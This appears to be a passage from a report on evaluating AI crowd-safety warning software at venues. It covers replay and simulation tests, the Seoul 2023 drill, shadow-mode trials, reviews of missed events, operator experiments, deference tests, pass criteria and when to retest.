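Lowering the limit to 5% takes 60 events without a miss, and lowering it to 1% takes 300. With one miss in 30 events, the limit rises to about 15%.

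The events have to be separate, because 30 one-minute readings from the same packed passage are closer to one event than to 30. Results from 30 dry evenings are also weak evidence of performance in rain.

To collect even 30 events, testers need to define danger as something that sometimes happens in real crowds without anyone getting hurt, such as more than 5 people per square metre in a marked area for at least a minute. *AI as an intervention*, a paper on medical AI, similarly suggests that early hospital trials can measure an outcome that occurs sooner than the one that matters and correlates with it. However, a crowd test based on density measures how well the software detects packed crowds, not how many deaths it prevents.

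### Six tests, from recorded video to real venues

| Test | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of past footage | Whether the software detects known build-ups, and how early | What would have happened if staff had acted differently |
| Simulated crowds | How the software handles extreme densities and rare faults | Whether real crowds look and move the same way |
| Drill with volunteers | How long alerts and orders take to get through | How an unwilling or frightened crowd behaves |
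| Shadow mode at live events | Alert rates, recall and calibration on the venue's own cameras | How alerts change people's decisions |
| Control-room exercise | Whether staff decide better with the software | How they behave after months of quiet shifts |
| Staggered introduction | Whether crowding and response times improve at real venues | How many deaths the software prevents |

The cheapest tests come first, so that a program that fails them never reaches a live event.

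In February, the International Electrotechnical Commission published a standard for replay tests, *Video surveillance systems for use in security applications* (2026). It covers density detection, among other functions, and grades scenes by difficulty, using factors such as darkness, a shaking camera or a blocked view. It also includes a test of whether the software detects faults in the video.

South Korea's internet security agency already certifies camera software by replaying recorded events such as intrusion, loitering and arson. The pass mark is 90%, according to Asia Economy's *ADT Caps Obtains Certification for Intelligent CCTV Performance Testing*. That pass mark means little without the number of recordings, because software that detects 27 of 30 events could still have a true miss rate of 24%.

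The certificate's timing rule would also work badly for crowds. According to Kim's *U+ Intelligent CCTV Receives KISA Certification in Intrusion, Loitering, and Arson Detection*, the software has to detect each event no earlier than two seconds before it happens and no later than ten seconds after. Under this rule, a forecast that gave a control room six minutes to act would count as an error. A replay test for crowds should instead count an alert as late if it leaves less time than the venue needs to respond.

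Good replay results may not carry over to a venue. The Comité d'évaluation found that, in the French trial, results in real surroundings differed from those in the laboratory tests held before the contracts were awarded, partly because the cameras were in different positions. Testers should therefore use footage the developer has never seen, taken from the venue's own cameras.

Simulated video can show densities that would be unsafe to create with people, and testers know exactly how many people are in each square metre. They can raise the density from 3 to 9 people per square metre and check that the reported figure keeps rising, because one program in the Hajj tests reported almost nobody in the fullest pictures. They can also run the same crowd twice, with a gate open and with it closed, to check a forecast that staff at a real event would invalidate by acting on it. But if the system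 misses none of 300 simulated build-ups, the 1% limit on its miss rate applies only to simulated crowds.

### The Seoul drill of October 2023

On 25 October 2023, four days before the first anniversary of the Itaewon crush, Seoul tested its new warning system with about 150 volunteers. People jostled one another in a narrow alley and then filed past a line of police while officials watched on large screens, according to South China Morning Post's *South Korea Halloween crush*. The system was to raise warnings at 3 people per square metre, below the 5 to 6 in the city's 2026 plan.

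The drill took place near Konkuk University Station with the police and fire service. Daum's *Seoul to implement alert system to manage overcrowded areas* describes how the software was designed to alert both services, along with the city and the district office. According to Asia Economy's *1st Anniversary of Itaewon Tragedy*, the drill mainly aimed to check whether these organisations worked together promptly and to fix any gaps. This was worth testing after the failures of 2022.

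A city can safely set off an alert with 150 volunteers standing at 3 people per square metre if it lowers the alert threshold for the day. The volunteers would fill 50 square metres, or 12.5 metres of an alley 4 metres wide. The city can then time every stage from the alert to the order. Researchers have put volunteers at 6 per square metre, but a city shouldn't need that density to test its radios. This drill doesn't test whether the software counts correctly in a packed crowd.

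Volunteers also know they are in a drill and stop when asked, so closing an alley will probably take longer on a real night. To make the drills harder for staff, at least one run should come without notice, and in another, nobody in one of the control rooms should answer.

### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the software runs at live events and its alerts are recorded but not shown to those in charge. Hospitals call this a silent trial. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one that tested a program for predicting from ultrasound images which infants with swollen kidneys will need surgery.

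The program's score for telling the two groups apart fell from 0.90 on its original data to 0.50 in the silent trial, which is no better than guessing. It flagged all 523 kidneys, so it had perfect recall but its output was useless for distinguishing between the groups.

The researchers suspected that the new patients differed in age and in which kidney was affected, but adjusting for this barely helped. The main cause was the file format, because the program had learned from JPEGs and the new pictures were PNGs. Saving them as JPEGs raised the score to about 0.85. Since that result came from the same pictures that had revealed the fault, the researchers retrained the program and ran a second silent trial with new pictures, in which it scored 0.91.

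A change in how a camera compresses video could have a similar effect on crowd software, and an operator looking at the picture might notice nothing.

Shadow mode can also help teams choose a system's settings. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, the results of a shadow trial informed the program's configuration and safety documents. Shadow mode can't show whether people would make better decisions, tire of the alerts or trust them too much. *TRIAGE*, a paper on evaluating medical AI, leaves those questions to trials in which staff see the output.

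Cities can't copy a standard method for silent trials from medicine. A review described in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) found that clear guidance is lacking and that researchers run these trials in very different ways.

Staff who don't see the alerts still act on what they see themselves. If a steward holds the entrance, the predicted crowding may not happen, and a correct forecast may look false. Reviewers should count these cases separately.

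The other problem is that the software might detect a real danger that nobody in the control room has noticed. An observer outside the room should therefore watch the alerts, check the video and call the commander if people seem to be at risk. These calls will spoil a few results, but keeping quiet to protect the data would be indefensible.

### Finding the events the software missed

The French users rarely looked for missed events. Reviewing a random sample of the periods without an alert is a poor way to find them when danger is rare.

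In the first festival example, the software caught eight dangerous ten-minute periods and missed two. If reviewers check a random 500 of the 9,960 periods without a timely alert, there is a 90% chance they will find neither miss. By the 3/n rule, finding no misses in a sample of 500 is compatible with misses in up to 0.6% of those periods, or about 60. Recall could be as low as 8 out of 68, or 12%.

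Sampling unevenly is better. Suppose 1,000 of the silent periods come from known bottlenecks at busy times. Reviewers can check all of them in about 17 hours by watching at ten times normal speed, which helped researchers see the waves at Mina. A random sample of 500 from the other 8,960 periods takes another eight hours. If reviewers find no missed events in that sample, the 8,960 periods could still contain about 54. The city should then publish a recall figure for the bottlenecks only, and say how little it knows about the rest.

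Reviewers shouldn't know which periods had alerts, so the sample should include some that did. Two people should judge each period separately, and a third should settle disagreements. When a crowd looks close to the limit, the reviewers should count heads in an area measured on the ground.

Video can't show crowding where there was no suitable camera, as at Gare de Lyon. Reviewers should also check stewards' radio messages, first-aid records and emergency calls, and count dangers outside the cameras' view as failures of the whole system, but not of the counting program.

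Camera faults are much easier to test because staff can create them safely. The Comité d'évaluation wanted staff in France to stage incidents such as abandoned bags and intrusions. A crowd-safety team could cover a lens, turn a camera or cut its connection before the public arrives. They could run 60 of these tests in a few days.

### Near misses are not deaths avoided

A near miss might be a crowd that exceeds the agreed limit for a minute, or one that stewards have to pull people out of, without serious injury. Near misses are useful because there are enough of them to compare. For each one, a city can measure how long staff took to act and how quickly the density fell.

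The number of near misses handled well is a very poor measure of lives saved. Nobody knows what share of near misses would otherwise have killed someone, but if it were one in 1,000, handling 40 of them well would prevent 0.04 deaths on average.

If near misses counted as successes, a company could double its number of "prevented crushes" by lowering the threshold for a near miss. If they counted as failures, staff would have a reason not to report them. Reviewers should therefore identify near misses from the video, using a definition written before the event.

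### An experiment with operators and commanders

South Korean authorities also hold exercises without a crowd. In October 2023, a district of Seoul practised using a shared emergency radio network with the police, the fire service and a hospital, according to Asia Economy's *Seongdong-gu's Full-Scale Safety Management Response in Preparation for Halloween*. Busan Metropolitan City describes a larger exercise based on a scenario of simultaneous explosions, fires and crowd accidents at a concert venue.

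Such a scenario is good practice for a rescue, but it tests less of what matters before a crush, when a commander has a doubtful warning and a crowd that still looks fine. Researchers would need an experiment that compares displays to find out whether software helps at that stage.

The following design uses 24 teams, each with a professional operator and a professional commander. Every team works three two-hour sessions, one with no AI, one with plain alerts such as "density above 5" and one with calibrated alerts like the model warning. Each session has 30 simulated camera feeds and nine planned moments:

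| Planned moment | Number per session |
|---|---|
| A dangerous build-up with a correct alert | 3 |
| A harmless crowd with a false alarm | 2 |
| A dangerous build-up with no alert | 2 |
| A camera failure, one that the software reports and one that it doesn't | 2 |

Without AI, teams see the same crowds and camera failures but no alerts. Three sets of scenarios rotate among the displays, so each scenario appears equally often with each display across all teams, and no team sees the same scenario twice.

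Nobody can pause the simulation. Stewards take as long to answer the radio as they do at real events, and a closure needs three minutes to take effect. The crowd responds to every order, so a queue grows outside a closed gate. Meanwhile, the team handles routine calls, such as lost children and blocked vehicles.

Before the experiment, three experienced commanders from elsewhere agree on which decisions would be sound at each minute, given what a team could know by then. A team that pauses entry on good evidence has decided well, even if the apparent danger turns out to be the result of a miscount. The assessors then score each team's decisions from a log of orders and times, without knowing which display the team had.

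| Outcome | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Time to a sound decision | Minutes from the start of the build-up; a team that never makes one counts as a failure, not as missing data |
| Needless closures | Closures that were not among the sound decisions, per hour |
| Errors caught | Separate shares for false alarms, missed build-ups and camera failures |
| Correct overrides | Share of wrong alerts that the team rejects |
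| Incorrect overrides | Share of correct alerts that the team rejects |

Both kinds of override matter, because a team that rejects everything gets a perfect score for correct ones. These invented results use the earlier costs of 33 for a needless closure and 99 for failing to act on a real danger. They assume that teams close a gate whenever they accept an alert:

| | Plain alerts | Calibrated alerts |
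|---|---|---|
| Wrong alerts rejected | 30 of 48 | 40 of 48 |
| Correct alerts rejected | 6 of 72 | 18 of 72 |
| Total loss in the experiment | 1,188 | 2,046 |
| Loss per correct alert if there are ten wrong ones for each | 132 | 80 |

Plain alerts do better in the experiment, where most alerts are correct, but calibrated alerts do better at a venue with ten wrong alerts for each correct one. Researchers should therefore weight the results by the mix of correct and wrong alerts found in shadow mode. The weighted results are still approximate, because people may reject more alerts of every kind after seeing so many wrong ones.

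The experiment would test each display on only 48 build-ups without an alert, which is enough to distinguish teams that notice half of them from teams that notice 80%, but not from teams that notice 60%. It would also probably overstate how often staff notice what the software misses, because nine incidents in two hours would keep them more alert than a normal shift does.

### Testing deference

Tests of deference can run on simulated data with the gates and loudspeakers disconnected:

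| Requirement | Test | Passing result |
|---|---|---|
| Stay within its authority | Simulate a density of 9 while nobody responds | The agreed messages go out, but no command that needs approval |
| Accept an override | Reject an alert and cancel an announcement halfway through | The alert closes and the announcement stops at once |
| Keep reporting | Let density rise after the commander rejects an alert | Readings continue, and a new alert comes only at the next agreed level |
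| Escalate only as agreed | Leave an alert unopened | It reaches the second operator after one minute and the deputy after two, and nobody else |

Testers should also combine problems. For example, a commander might approve a gate closure just as the connection fails, then cancel it. When the connection returns, the old order must not reach the gate. In another test, two commanders could send opposite orders within the same second.

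Here the 3/n rule is less of an obstacle, because a computer can run thousands of variations overnight. If 3,000 runs produce no violation, the true rate is probably below 0.1% under similar conditions. Testers should also check the software's permissions, because a program without access to the gate controls can't close a gate, however it behaves in an unusual situation.

An override is of little use if the person on duty can't activate it. In the French trial, according to the Comité d'évaluation, operators couldn't pause the analysis on a camera themselves and had to ask the system's administrators. Testers should therefore try the override from an ordinary operator's account during a normal shift.

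### Introducing the software one group of venues at a time

Suppose a city has 12 venues and switches on the alerts at three of them every two months, in random order. Until the last group starts, the city can compare venues that have alerts with venues that don't. If crowding falls everywhere because of a cold spring, the city won't mistake this for an effect of the software. Without the random order, the best-run venues would probably volunteer first and make the software look better than it is.

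The software should run in shadow mode at each venue until that venue's start date, so that the city has the same measurements before and after. The main outcomes could be the minutes each area spends above 5 people per square metre, the time staff take to act and the number of needless closures. The city should record which staff move between venues, because they may bring new habits to a place where the alerts are still off.

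Twelve venues are far too few to measure the software's effect on deaths. If each venue had a 1-in-20 chance of a fatal crush each year, there would be a 54% chance of none at any of them in a year, even without the software.

### Who decides whether it passes

The city should write down the criteria before it sees any results. Kwong and colleagues did this with a target of 90% sensitivity, which their clinical experts chose because missing a blocked kidney would be especially harmful.

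AllGhayth and colleagues propose that a drone program's error should vary by no more than about 12% between repeated runs, a limit they took from their own results on degraded footage. On clean footage, their recommended method's error varied by about 52%. A limit chosen in advance for all conditions would have exposed this variation. But they are right to ask for a limit on the worst run as well as the average.

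These criteria are a suggested starting point for a large venue:

| Measure | Pass before staff see live alerts | Stop during live use |
|---|---|---|
| Build-ups at known bottlenecks | At most 1 of 60 missed, counting late alerts as misses | Two missed at one event |
| Time an alert waits for an operator | Never more than 2 minutes | More than 5 minutes |
| Camera failures | All 60 staged failures reported within 30 seconds | An old reading shown as live |
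| Staff decisions in the experiment | At least as many sound decisions in time as without AI, and no more needless closures | Two needless closures of the same gate at one event |
| Deference | No violation in 3,000 runs | One violation |

Even with only one miss in 60, the true miss rate could be about 8%, so passing wouldn't justify having fewer stewards. Stopping means returning to shadow mode, which staff also need to rehearse. If the alerts disappear during a busy evening, operators will have to watch screens they may have stopped checking, and the commander may need to slow entry until extra help arrives.

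Neither the company that sells the software nor the department that bought it should judge the results. A suitable panel would include a crowd-safety specialist, a commander from another city, a statistician, a researcher who studies how people use automation and someone who represents visitors. In France, the independent members and the users approved the technical findings together. It would be better to let users correct factual errors but let only the independent members vote. The department could still refuse a system that passed, but it shouldn't be able to use one that failed.

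### When to test again

A pass applies to a particular program, set of cameras and place. Some changes need only a short check:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New venue | Ground measurements, replay with local footage, shadow mode and a drill |
| Camera moved, replaced or given new video settings | Ground measurements, hand counts and staged failures for that camera |
| New version of the counting or forecasting program | Replay, simulated crowds and shadow mode |
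| New threshold | Replay, and a check of how many alerts operators would receive |
| New display, staffing or chain of command | Control-room exercise and deference tests |
| A crowd or weather unlike any in the tests | Shadow mode, with percentages hidden until there are enough results |

The venue can't rely on the software to detect when it needs a new test, since the drone program's own check missed blurred video. The venue therefore needs to log every change to its cameras and programs, and to run a test every year even if the log is empty. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of AI in medicine, found limited direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire such programs in practice, so it offers venues few examples to copy.

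New versions of the system are the easiest change to overlook, because a company may install them remotely. The contract should forbid the company from doing this without the venue's approval and require it to keep the old version available. Before switching, the venue can run both versions on the same live video for several events. Reviewers can start with the periods where the versions disagree, which might be a few dozen out of thousands. They still need to check a sample of the rest, because both versions may miss the same crowd.
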